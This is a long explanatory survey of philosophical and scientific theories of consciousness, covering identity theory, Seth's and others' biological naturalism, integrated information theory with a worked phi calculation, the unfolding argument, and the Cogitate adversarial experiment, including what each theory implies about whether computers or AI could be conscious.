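*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (2021), by Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and Michael Herzog, sets out a different list and applies it to 13 theories. A theory should explain the standard experimental contrasts, such as between waking and dreamless sleep, or between a picture that someone sees and one that is flashed but not seen. It should specify what follows for networks much smaller or larger than a brain, and which systems other than humans are conscious. It should also include an answer to the unfolding argument, which concerns networks with feedback loops. For any such network, engineers could in principle build a larger one without loops that gives the same outputs over a limited time. If consciousness required loops, the two networks would differ in experience while giving identical reports, so no experiment based on reports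 could confirm the difference.

The lists overlap on boundaries and on which systems count, which suggests that these demands don't depend on favouring field theories. Johnson's eight problems don't include the standard contrasts, a serious omission in a plan for a science. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, though, say elsewhere in their paper on slicing that theories should fit the effects of anaesthetics and the evidence from blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. A theory that meets such demands may still not be testable. In a dissertation mainly about integrated information theory, Hanson argues that the theory's problems with falsifiability extend to all contemporary theories of consciousness.

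Most of these criteria are neutral about functionalism. Johnson's scale problem explicitly allows a theory to begin with computations, and his reality mapping problem counts against functionalism only if the arguments from rocks and popcorn succeed. The demand for a physical measure is less neutral. Functionalists can offer a measure, as Fekete and colleagues do, but Gómez-Emilsson and Percy want one on which cutting a system does not multiply experience. A functionalist who accepts the token reading cannot meet that requirement, so meeting it is not independent evidence for a field theory.

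The unfolding argument poses a problem for physicalist theories. It assumes that reports and other outputs are the only evidence of experience, though it doesn't assume functionalism. If they are the only evidence, nobody could confirm that two systems with the same outputs differ in experience. Physicalist theories imply that such systems can differ. A field theorist, for example, expects a difference when a chip copies a neuron's effects without its electromagnetic field.

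## Identity theory and biological theories

According to the type-identity theory, each kind of experience is a kind of brain process. U. T. Place proposed the modern version in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), and J. J. C. Smart defended it in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). They compared it to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. People talked about lightning for thousands of years without knowing anything about electricity, so "lightning" and "electrical discharge" don't mean the same thing. But the lightning is the discharge, not a further effect of it. Similarly, someone can know that she has a toothache without knowing that she has a brain, and the ache may still be a process in her brain.

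One objection to identity theory is that an after-image can be orange although nothing in the brain is orange. Place and Smart replied that the experience isn't orange either. Smart suggested that someone who reports an orange after-image means roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees an orange. Her report leaves open whether what is going on is physical, so neuroscientists can discover that it is.

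Smart identified sensations with brain processes mainly because this was the simpler view. If sensations were something more than brain processes, scientists would need extra laws to link each sensation to its process, and those laws would have no other use. But functionalists don't need these laws either, so simplicity favours the identity theory over dualism but not over functionalism.

### Hungry octopuses

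Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that the identity theory is too ambitious. Its defenders must find a single physical-chemical state that a creature is in whenever it feels pain, whether mammal, reptile, octopus or alien, and must do the same for every other psychological state. If mammals and octopuses both get hungry but are in different physical states when they do, the theory is false.

An identity theorist can make the weaker claim that identities hold only within a species, so that pain is one process in humans and another in octopuses. But something must make both processes pain, and the obvious candidate is that they play the same role, which is what functionalists say.

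Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that the retreat is necessary. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they argue that a state is multiply realized only if relevantly different mechanisms perform relevantly the same function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't pass this test, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull the cork. Many supposed examples from neuroscience fail it too. In one of these, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets came to respond to light with it. But the rerouted area developed cells arranged much like those of ordinary visual cortex, so the mechanism was similar, and the ferrets saw less sharply than normal, so the function was only partly the same.

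William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that Putnam used a coarser standard for comparing mental states than for comparing brain states. An octopus and a dog both count as hungry only if we ignore large differences in how they look for food and what they eat. If we ignore differences between their brains to the same extent, their brains may also count as in the same state. Neuroscientists routinely ignore such differences when they identify corresponding brain areas in different species.

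These replies weaken Putnam's evidence from real animals, but they don't show that pain could occur only in nervous tissue. All the animals we know of might share a mechanism that evolution happened to find, and other mechanisms might also produce pain.

### Pain without the brain process

Saul Kripke's objection, from lectures he gave in 1970, concerns what is possible. His argument goes roughly as follows:

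1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" each pick out the same thing in every possible situation in which they pick out anything.
2. So if pain is C-fibre firing, neither could occur without the other.
3. It seems that either could occur without the other.
4. Nobody can explain this appearance away.
5. Therefore pain is probably not C-fibre firing.

The fourth step is the contentious one. It also seems that heat could exist without the motion of molecules, but Kripke could explain this by saying that we are imagining something else that produces the sensation of heat and mistaking it for heat. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels just like pain is pain, so we can't be imagining something else that feels the same.

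Physicalists reply that the appearance comes from the special way we think about our experiences, which we acquire by having them. You can think about pain by attending to a pain or recalling one, whereas you think about C-fibres through what you have learned from textbooks. Neither way of thinking reveals that both are about the same process, so you can always imagine one without the other. Brian Loar based his defence of physicalism on this idea.

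David Chalmers asks whether a zombie would have these special concepts. If it would, he argues, they can't explain our knowledge of our own experience, because a zombie has no such knowledge. If it wouldn't, the physical facts don't explain why we have the concepts. Physicalists can answer that this second gap has the same source as the first, because we use the special way of thinking again when we describe these concepts as containing real pain. This answer is consistent, but it persuades only people who already have some reason to accept the identity.

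Kripke's argument against identity theory also applies to functionalism. It seems just as possible for a system to be in a state with the role of pain and feel nothing, so anyone who identifies pain with such a state needs the same kind of reply as an identity theorist.

### Searle's causal powers

John Searle called his view biological naturalism. He held that neural processes cause consciousness and that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of water although no single molecule is liquid. For him, the biological property that matters is the brain's power to cause experience. He thought a program lacks this power because it only specifies how to manipulate symbols, and he meant his Chinese room to illustrate this.

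Searle allowed that an artificial system with the same causal powers as the brain would be conscious, just as an artificial heart can pump blood. But he never specified which features of neurons provide those powers, so it is hard to say what would count against his view. A machine that behaved exactly like a person would not count against it, because he denied that behaviour guarantees experience. His successors try to identify the relevant features.

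### Bodies that keep themselves going

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) uses Searle's term "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories that treat perception as the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. When the signals don't match the guess, the brain revises the guess or the body acts to change the signals.

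Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body, such as blood pressure and temperature. Their main purpose is control, so a predicted value can serve as a target, like the setting on a thermostat. Seth thinks experiences differ in character because the predictions behind them serve different purposes. On his view, visual experiences present objects in space because visual predictions help work out what is there, and emotions feel good or bad because bodily predictions help keep the organism alive. He speculates that all other experience may rest on a shapeless feeling of simply being alive.

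Individual cells regulate themselves too. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes seem to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so a spike that carries a signal may also protect the cell. Cells are also autopoietic, which means they continually rebuild their own components and the boundary around them, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. Seth concludes that we can't separate what a living system does from what it is.

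He connects this upkeep to perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms persist. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of sensory signals $s$ according to the organism's model of itself and its surroundings. The surprise of those signals is $-\ln p(s)$, so a signal with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. An organism can't calculate this directly, but it can reduce a quantity that is never smaller:

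$$F = -\ln p(s) + D, \qquad D \geq 0$$

Here $F$ is the variational free energy, and $D$ measures how far the organism's guess about the causes of its signals is from the best possible guess. To stay alive, an organism must stay within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37°C. Under the principle, this amounts to keeping surprise low on average. Seth suggests that metabolism, self-maintenance and perception all minimize free energy in the same physical sense, though he admits that researchers dispute what this equivalence means.

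This step needs more support than he gives it. Metabolism involves thermodynamic free energy, which is energy available to do work, whereas $F$ is defined by a probabilistic model. He cites Landauer's principle as one link between them. The principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, but that minimum applies to laptops as well as cells, so it doesn't connect experience to life in particular.

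Seth also leaves open what distinguishes conscious organisms from other organisms. If bacteria metabolize and rebuild themselves without feeling anything, being alive is not enough for consciousness. He suggests that conscious organisms may combine many kinds of signal to survive. But that is a functional difference, and he needs a further argument that a non-living system with the same kind of integration would feel nothing.

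Scientists have begun to measure whether a system's large-scale activity is causally closed, meaning that information about the system's smaller parts adds nothing to what that activity already determines about what the system will do next. Conventional computers are closed in this way by design, but Seth doubts that brains are, because evolution has entangled their functions with their chemistry. If brains turned out to be closed at some level well above metabolism, he would lose much of his reason for thinking that metabolism can't be left out.

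### Spiders, corals and other replies to Seth

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth that consciousness depends on biology but thinks Seth is wrong to base the case on prediction. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades in his den ambushing prey. Females won't come to him, so he must leave to mate, which exposes him to surprises. A male who always minimized surprise would therefore have no offspring. Seth had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. But the spider in his den is already keeping everything the same, and reproduction isn't a way of doing that.

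Corals raise a different problem. Many release eggs and sperm into the sea in response to cues from their surroundings, which succeeds only if others nearby do it at the same time. A coral never receives any signal about whether its timing was good, so good timing can't reduce its future surprise. Godfrey-Smith argues that if the spread of genes for good timing counts as feedback to the population, then "prediction" is only a metaphor and puts no constraint on what individuals do. His examples count against the claim that all behaviour serves prediction. Seth could still say that experience depends on metabolism, or that perception in complex animals works by prediction, which Godfrey-Smith thinks may be true.

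In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may be unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use the free energy principle to design AI systems, and some experimental chips work in continuous time with precise timing relations. If self-maintenance is useful to organisms, it may be useful in machines too. A biological naturalist who ties consciousness to one of these properties may soon have to call a machine conscious, or else keep switching to other properties only because machines still lack them.

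Seth can accept part of this, since he says that a machine might be alive in the relevant sense and that life need not be based on carbon. But the more kinds of machine he counts as living, the less informative his claim that only living things are conscious becomes. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to his article, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material give us reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Seth also cites such creations, including clumps of frog cells that organize themselves into moving "xenobots", but as evidence of how much living material can do.

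*Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* argues that the free energy principle, if correct, makes conscious language models more likely. The principle describes organisms as minimizing surprise, and developers similarly train language models to make the next word in a text less surprising. Seth's best answer is that an organism's predictions help maintain the body that makes them, while a language model continues to exist however badly it predicts.

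In a reply written after discussing the subject with Seth, Beren explains experience by how a mind is organized. We experience a single world of sights and sounds because our brains combine the senses to find threats and opportunities, and we experience weighing up options because our brains weigh them up. On this view, a machine with the same organization would have the same experiences. Beren assumes that everything has some kind of inner perspective, though a rock's has no content. But the explanations would work without that assumption, and they resemble Seth's account of why emotions feel good or bad. Both explain the character of an experience by what the underlying process is for, which leaves open whether that process has to be a living one.

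### Brain waves in flies

Godfrey-Smith's own proposal concerns nervous systems rather than life in general. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) says that nervous systems combine two kinds of activity. Cells signal to particular other cells across synapses, and electrical activity also rises and falls rhythmically across large parts of the brain. These large-scale oscillations, which scalp electrodes can pick up as brain waves, depend largely on ions crossing cell membranes in flows too weak to make a neuron fire. He conjectures that this combination of activities is central to felt experience.

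Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. In one study, researchers moved a shape across a fly's field of view and recorded a brain response that oscillated at 20 to 30 cycles per second. The response varied with the shape and with reward, and it was much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state. A slower brain wave didn't show this pattern.

In a later experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates, so that a fly's brain activity would reflect the flicker of whichever object it attended to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. After the researchers activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to associate the smaller object with reward, the flies attended to it more often, and the faster oscillations synchronized with its flicker.

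Godfrey-Smith also thinks the oscillations fit the character of experience. Experience at any moment is a whole, with some things in the foreground, others in the background, and everything affected by mood and energy. If experience depends on a pattern that spreads across the brain, anything that alters the pattern will tend to change the whole experience at once.

The fly experiments link oscillations to attention, but it is uncertain whether flies feel anything when they attend. Even in humans, oscillations might accompany experience without contributing to it. If researchers could suppress the oscillations while leaving synaptic signalling intact, and people still reported normal experiences, that would count against Godfrey-Smith's view. Such an experiment would be hard to do because the oscillations affect when neurons fire.

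He doubts that present computers could be conscious, because a program can represent an oscillation without any such wave passing through the hardware. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he argues that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce these oscillations. But in his 2023 talk he allowed that a conscious artificial system might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as us.

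### Block and the mechanisms beneath computation

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Ned Block argues that many theories of consciousness overlook the mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block calls these mechanisms subcomputational and thinks they may be necessary for consciousness. His main example is the brain's mixture of electrical and chemical signalling. A signal usually travels along a neuron electrically, crosses to the next neuron as a chemical, and becomes electrical again.

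According to Closer To Truth's *Block's Biological Reductionism*, Block takes this seriously because the known cases of consciousness are electrochemical. But as Block has long pointed out, the known cases also share many of the functions that the electrochemical mechanism performs, so they don't show whether consciousness depends on the mechanism or on those functions. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Block, says he is open to the possibility that different chemical reactions with the same physiology would also support consciousness.

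The need for both speed and learning could also explain why nervous systems are electrochemical. Godfrey-Smith points out that a brain that only broadcast chemicals might be too slow for a complex animal, while a purely electrical one would be fast but might have difficulty rewiring itself through experience. Chemical synapses make learning easier because they are easy to modify. If evolution favoured electrochemical brains for these reasons, we would expect to find them in every intelligent animal, whether or not experience depends on them.

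If some animals had purely electrical nervous systems and we had good independent evidence that they were conscious, that would count strongly against Block's suggestion. A machine that behaved as if it were conscious would not settle the matter, because Block thinks a system can make information available for reasoning and report without feeling anything.

### When biology would rule out a non-living mind

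The philosopher Bradford Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, asks which claim about consciousness and biology people need to settle to know whether a non-biological system could be conscious. Many familiar claims are unsuitable. For example, even if pain in humans correlates perfectly with one neural state, it may correlate equally well with the function of that state, which a machine could share. Machines might also be conscious because of silicon states that no human has.

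Other claims would rule out non-biological consciousness, but their falsity wouldn't imply that it is possible. Saad compares these claims in terms of an experience's base, a physical state that is sufficient for the experience under the laws of nature and has no smaller part that is sufficient.

| Claim | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A neural state correlates perfectly with pain in humans | non-biological consciousness may be possible | it may still be impossible |
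| Every experience is identical to a biological state | impossible | may still be impossible, because biological states might produce experiences without being identical to them |
| Every experience has a biological base | impossible | may still be impossible, because the base might be only partly biological |
| Nothing can have an experience without having a biological state | impossible | biology is no obstacle, though something else might be |

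Views on which the base is partly biological are easy to construct. On one version of global workspace theory, for instance, an experience requires both that the brain broadcast information widely and that neurons do the broadcasting. Saad also describes what he calls tethering views, on which the base is purely functional but only a living brain can produce the right functions. A functionalist who accepts a tethering view agrees with Seth that no computer will be conscious.

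Saad calls the claim in the last row the biological requirement. He doesn't argue that it is true, but he recommends asking by default whether it is, because it follows from every view that excludes non-biological consciousness purely on biological grounds. He admits that the requirement is an imperfect guide. If we learned that stars were conscious, it would be false, but we might know little more about machine consciousness.

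By this standard, Seth's position is the only one of the four that clearly excludes non-living minds. Searle allowed for artefacts with the right causal powers, Godfrey-Smith for hardware that isn't alive, and Block, on Carroll's account, for different chemistry. Saad notes that philosophers sympathetic to identifying experiences with biological states, including Block, occasionally concede that non-biological systems might be conscious. A property can be biological in the sense that organisms have it, even if other things could have it too.

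### Describing biology as function

Functionalists mainly reply to these theories that biological properties are functional properties at a finer grain. Lycan and Dennett have both argued that there is no sharp line between biological and functional properties. Metabolism is a set of chemical reactions that perform certain tasks, a synapse passes on signals, and a membrane lets some ions through and blocks others. If consciousness depends on any of these, the functionalist can add it to the description of what the system does.

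Seth is willing to accept this, but says life still matters even if a finer-grained functional description captures metabolism and self-maintenance. He also points out that a function need not be a computation. Digestion is a function of the gut, but by definition it involves real food, so a computer that simulates digestion doesn't perform it. SelfAwarePatterns reports a similar answer from Block, who says that looking for computations at lower and lower levels will eventually lead to something that isn't one, unless the physical world is itself made of information. This answer is an objection to the claim that the right computation is enough for consciousness, but not to versions of functionalism that allow non-computational functions.

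Kleiner tries to define biological naturalism so that it cannot be redescribed as a form of functionalism. He generalizes Putnam's functionalism by replacing the machine table with any mathematical description. He then defines biological naturalism as the view that no such description meets all three of these conditions: it fits every creature that can feel pain, it does not fit the separate parts of such a creature, and it determines which sensory inputs cause the creature pain.

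This definition has odd results. If pain were C-fibre firing, and scientists could describe that firing mathematically, the identity theory could count as a form of functionalism. If a person made of tiny inhabited ships existed, as in Block's example, any description that fitted every creature in pain would fit both the person and the crews. Biological naturalism would then be true by definition, for a reason unrelated to life.

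The functionalist reply is correct, but it doesn't settle whether a non-living system could be conscious. If a functional description of metabolism specifies the materials, only systems with those materials fit it, and the functionalist has in effect accepted a physicalist theory in the narrow sense. If it leaves the materials out, the functionalist must show that the omitted details make no difference to experience, which biological theorists deny.

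Biological theorists must also defend the level of detail they choose, not just show that a brain's functions are hard to separate from its material. The engineer Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting designs worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. The chips' functions were inseparable from their material, but nobody takes this as a sign that they were conscious. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, treat the level of detail on which experience depends as the question to be settled, and theories about substrates as claims about which materials can realize the organization at a given level.

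## Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), introduced by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2004, ties consciousness to how the parts of a physical system affect one another. According to the theory, the system's material doesn't matter, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows for a conscious silicon brain whose causal structure resembles ours. But running the right program is not enough, because the same program can run on hardware whose parts affect one another differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains that the properties that matter on this theory are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

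IIT is an unusual physicalist theory, but it still counts as one in the narrow sense because it holds that experience depends on the hardware and not just on the program. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that because IIT allows consciousness in many materials, it may be compatible with a functionalism that describes systems in finer detail. Such a functionalism would define experience by the causal roles of the hardware's parts, whatever program the hardware runs.

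### From experience to physical systems

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start with six axioms, which are properties they think every conceivable experience has. For each axiom they infer a postulate, which is a requirement on any physical system that has experiences. Most theorists instead start with the brain and ask how it produces experience.

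| Property | Axiom about experience | Postulate about the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | there is an experience | its units can affect things and respond to them |
| Intrinsicality | it exists for itself | its units affect one another |
| Information | it is this specific experience | its current state specifies a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | it is one whole | it does this as a whole, and not as separate parts |
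| Exclusion | it has definite limits | a definite set of units does this |
| Composition | it has a structure | groups of its units have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

Proponents of integrated information theory use "physical" to mean only what an experimenter can observe and manipulate. They think a complete account of how a system's states lead to one another would leave nothing out, so they see no need for the hidden inner properties that Russellian monists believe in.

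The step from axioms to postulates is an inference to a good explanation, not a proof, and it is weakest for exclusion. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) defend the theory against several misunderstandings. They find the exclusion axiom reasonable but admit that it isn't obvious from introspection. You can tell that your experience includes the whole room and not just its left half, but you couldn't notice if part of your brain also had a smaller experience of its own.

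### How to calculate integrated information

The calculation in version 4.0 applies to units, such as neurons or logic gates, that change state in discrete steps. It requires a table of how probable each next state is, given each possible present state. In outline:

1. Find the cause and the effect that the system's current state specifies most strongly. The effect, for example, is a next state that the current state makes much more probable than chance.
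2. Divide the units into parts and replace the influence of one part on another with random noise. Measure how much this weakens the link to the cause and the effect. Do this for every possible division, and keep the one that makes the least difference relative to the number of connections it could cut.
3. Do the same for every set of units that overlaps with this one, and keep the set with the highest result.

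Let $p$ be the probability of the specified next state in the intact system, and let $q$ be its probability after the division. The loss on the effect side is

$$\varphi_e = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q}.$$

A similar formula gives the loss on the cause side. The system's integrated information, $\varphi_s$, is the smaller of the two losses for the division that makes the least difference.

Suppose two units, A and B, copy each other at each step. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on, so $p = 1$. If noise replaces B's influence on A, A is equally likely to be on or off next, and $q$ falls to ½. If noise replaces both influences, $q$ falls to ¼. Now suppose that B still copies A, but A takes its state from a switch outside the pair. B has no influence on A to begin with, so replacing it with noise changes nothing.

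| System | Influence replaced with noise | $q$ | Loss | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B copy each other | B on A | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| A and B copy each other | both | ¼ | 2 | 1 |
| only B copies A | B on A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the pair that copy each other, the two divisions tie at a loss of 1 per connection. The theory's rule for ties is to use the larger total, and the cause side gives the same figures, so $\varphi_s = 2$. Neither unit has any integrated information by itself, because if we hold B fixed, A's next state doesn't depend on A. The two units therefore form a whole. In the one-way chain $\varphi_s = 0$, as it is in any network, however large, in which signals travel only forwards.

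After finding a whole, a theorist works out the causes and effects of every group of units inside it and how these overlap. According to IIT, this structure is identical to the experience. The integrated information of its components adds up to $\Phi$, which measures the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues describe an application to visual space. In a flat grid of units, splitting any group of neighbours cuts a link, and these groups overlap just as the regions of a visual scene do. Supporters take this to explain why a scene looks spread out.

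### The exclusion rule

The third step of the calculation determines the boundaries of a conscious subject. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, a system of three units has an integrated information of 0.13, two of its units together have 0.17, and one of those two alone has 0.06. Under the theory, the pair is conscious, but the single unit and the set of three are not, because they overlap with the pair, which has a higher value. The same rule determines the scale, so neurons count as the brain's units only if no finer or coarser division gives a higher value.

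One conscious system can therefore never contain another. If engineers linked two people's brains so densely that the pair had more integrated information than either brain, each person would stop being a separate subject, even if both went on talking as before. A small change in the wiring could also change which set has the highest value, and so whether a system counts as one subject or several. This matters when someone slices the system. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find such sharp lines implausible.

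IIT also conflicts with Maudlin's premise that the same physical activity always brings the same experience. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues say that neurons that are silent but could fire still contribute to your experience, whereas neurons that a drug has prevented from firing do not. This prediction would be hard to confirm. If the neurons would have stayed silent anyway, the drug doesn't change the rest of your brain's activity, and you give the same report with or without it.

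### A computer that simulates four units

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a system of four on–off units and a 117-unit computer that simulates it. The computer's units include a clock, a store for the program and registers that hold the four simulated states. The computer takes eight steps to work out each new state, but it always goes through the same sequence of states as the target system.

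According to IIT, the four target units form one whole with a high $\Phi$ for its size. The computer as a whole has no integrated information and breaks up into 24 small wholes, each with a $\Phi$ of 6 or less. When the researchers programmed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system, its causal structure hardly changed, although the new target's structure was very different from the old one's. Parts of a conventional computer communicate through narrow bottlenecks, and some parts, such as a clock, drive others that don't affect them in return. A bigger computer of the same design would have the same problem. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experience.

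A functionalist will object that we have analyzed the wrong parts. If we treated each register as one large unit and every eight steps as one step, the four registers would seem to affect one another just as the target's units do. IIT doesn't allow this, because a large unit counts only if it is more integrated than any of its parts. Otherwise, Albantakis and colleagues argue, a theorist could create an integrated whole out of components that are not integrated. The machinery that updates the registers doesn't divide into four units that meet this condition.

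IIT thus meets Kanai and Ma's demand that critics name the structure a simulation lacks. The remaining dispute is about whether the rule on large units is justified. It is unclear why the integration inside a neuron should affect what a person feels if the neuron would affect its neighbours in the same way without that integration.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual neuron replacement to criticize IIT's rejection of functionalism. Under IIT, the result depends on what replaces the neurons. Separate chips with the same connections might preserve the causal structure, if each chip qualified as a unit. If a single conventional computer did all the neurons' work instead, the person would talk as before but, according to IIT, would lose the experience. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional designs and leave open whether quantum computers,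 or "neuromorphic" computers that imitate the brain's parallel wiring, could be conscious.

### The unfolding argument

IIT implies that a network with loops can be conscious while a network without loops never is. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this implication to argue against the theory. Unfolding a network means replacing its loops with extra units while keeping its behaviour the same.

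Suppose a circuit must report whether it has received an odd number of 1s so far. An engineer can build it from one XOR gate whose output returns as an input at the next step. But a row of gates would also work, if each gate combined the result so far with one more input. For a thousand inputs the row needs about a thousand gates, but it gives the same answers and has no loops. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

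1. Scientists study consciousness with physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
2. For any network with loops, there could be a network without loops that has the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment on inputs and outputs can tell two such networks apart.
4. Measurements of what happens inside the networks don't help, because how such activity relates to consciousness is what scientists are trying to find out.
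5. Therefore no experiment can show that one of the networks is conscious and the other is not.

Stimulating the brain directly makes no difference, because the stimulation is just another input. The argument also works in reverse, since a network that behaved like a sleeping person could have arbitrarily high integrated information. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or outside science. The unfolded network is a counterexample if we judge consciousness by reports, and if supporters say the network isn't conscious, their only reason is the theory itself. The argument also applies to Victor Lamme's theory that visual experience begins when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones.

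### Replies to the unfolding argument

Supporters of IIT accept that unfolding is possible but deny that every case has to be testable. Marshall and colleagues propose testing the theory first in healthy adults, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then extending it to patients, animals and machines. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute with functionalists depends on which theory better explains human consciousness. This answers the fourth premise. Scientists can't assume at the outset that a kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, but once they find that it reliably accompanies reported experience, they can use it to infer consciousness where there are no reports.

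This is a good reply to the charge that IIT is outside science, but it supports the theory's claims about machines less well. In healthy people, loops and ordinary human functions always occur together, so evidence from people can't show which of the two an unfolded network would need in order to be conscious. Block made a similar argument about roles and realizers.

The argument may also prove too much, because it applies equally to global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting in the brain. A giant lookup table could give the same outputs without broadcasting anything, and no experiment on inputs and outputs could show that the table lacked experience. Anyone who accepts the argument against IIT must therefore reject global workspace theory too, unless its proponents agree to judge consciousness by behaviour alone.

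*Time consciousness* traces the dispute to the assumption that a system receives an input at one moment and gives its output at another, and that nothing in between matters. Supporters of IIT can't easily reply by rejecting this assumption, because IIT 4.0 also divides time into discrete steps.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) respond in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that IIT implies consciousness has no effects, and so undermines its own axioms. The axioms rest on what people say about their experience. But an unfolded copy of a theorist would write down the same six axioms without having the experience they describe, so the theorist's own experience doesn't seem to be what makes her write them. Supporters of IIT reply that experience does have effects. According to the published version of *Integrated information theory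 (IIT) 4.0*, only what exists for itself can truly cause anything, so we cause our actions and our neurons do not. Even if that is right, the copy produces the same words as we do without any such cause. Functionalists raise the same difficulty about beliefs that fail to track consciousness.

### Evidence from brains

IIT offers an explanation for some puzzling facts about brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people don't seem to need it for conscious experience. Its circuits work largely in separate modules and send signals forward, so they should have little integrated information. During some seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire together and the patient loses consciousness. According to the theory, a brain locked into one pattern has few possible states and so specifies little information.

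The theory also inspired a useful clinical test. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response from the scalp. In conscious people the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, while in deep sleep and anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. The perturbational complexity index quantifies this difference, and doctors use it to assess brain-injured patients who can't communicate. Barrett and colleagues think nobody would have developed the index without some version of IIT. But they call it a proxy for integrated information rather than an approximation of it, and say the results arguably fit global workspace theory as well.

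### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate consortium designed an experiment to test these two theories against each other. Supporters of both agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports the results for 256 people. MRI was used to scan 120 of them, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded from outside the head, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

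The participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, in three orientations, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot a few targets, and the main analyses used pictures irrelevant to this task. The pictures were easy to see, so a faint stimulus could not explain a failed prediction. Supporters of IIT expected the basis of experience to be at the back of the cortex, while workspace theorists gave a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

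| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what someone sees? | the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal data | the prefrontal cortex as well | category in both regions, but orientation reliably only at the back; prefrontal data added nothing |
| How does the brain maintain the experience? | activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it vanishes | lasting information about category at the back, but not about orientation; no prefrontal burst at the end |
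| Which areas work together? | lasting synchrony between early and later visual areas | brief synchrony between visual and prefrontal areas | only brief, low-frequency synchrony; the agreed measure supported neither theory |

The missing synchrony was the most direct failure for IIT. According to the theory, the connections among the units help determine the experience, so the relevant areas should have stayed synchronized for as long as people saw the picture. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the researchers may have missed synchrony that was there. IIT met the agreed standard on the second question, but information about the orientation of faces faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer.

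The workspace theory also failed an important test. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the beginning and the end of a picture, although electrodes elsewhere did. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They point out that the experiment tested where each theory's supporters locate consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical core. A supporter of IIT could give up the prediction about the back of the cortex and keep everything else, including the conclusion about computers. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for a further test in mice and non-human primates.

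### Whether the theory is scientific

A prominent group of researchers has called IIT pseudoscience. According to *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*, one of their complaints was that the theory would count a suitable grid of logic gates as conscious even while the gates were doing nothing. The pair of units that copy each other raises the same worry, since the theory attributes a minimal experience to it unless it is part of a more integrated system. The researchers also complained that no prediction specific to the theory had come true.

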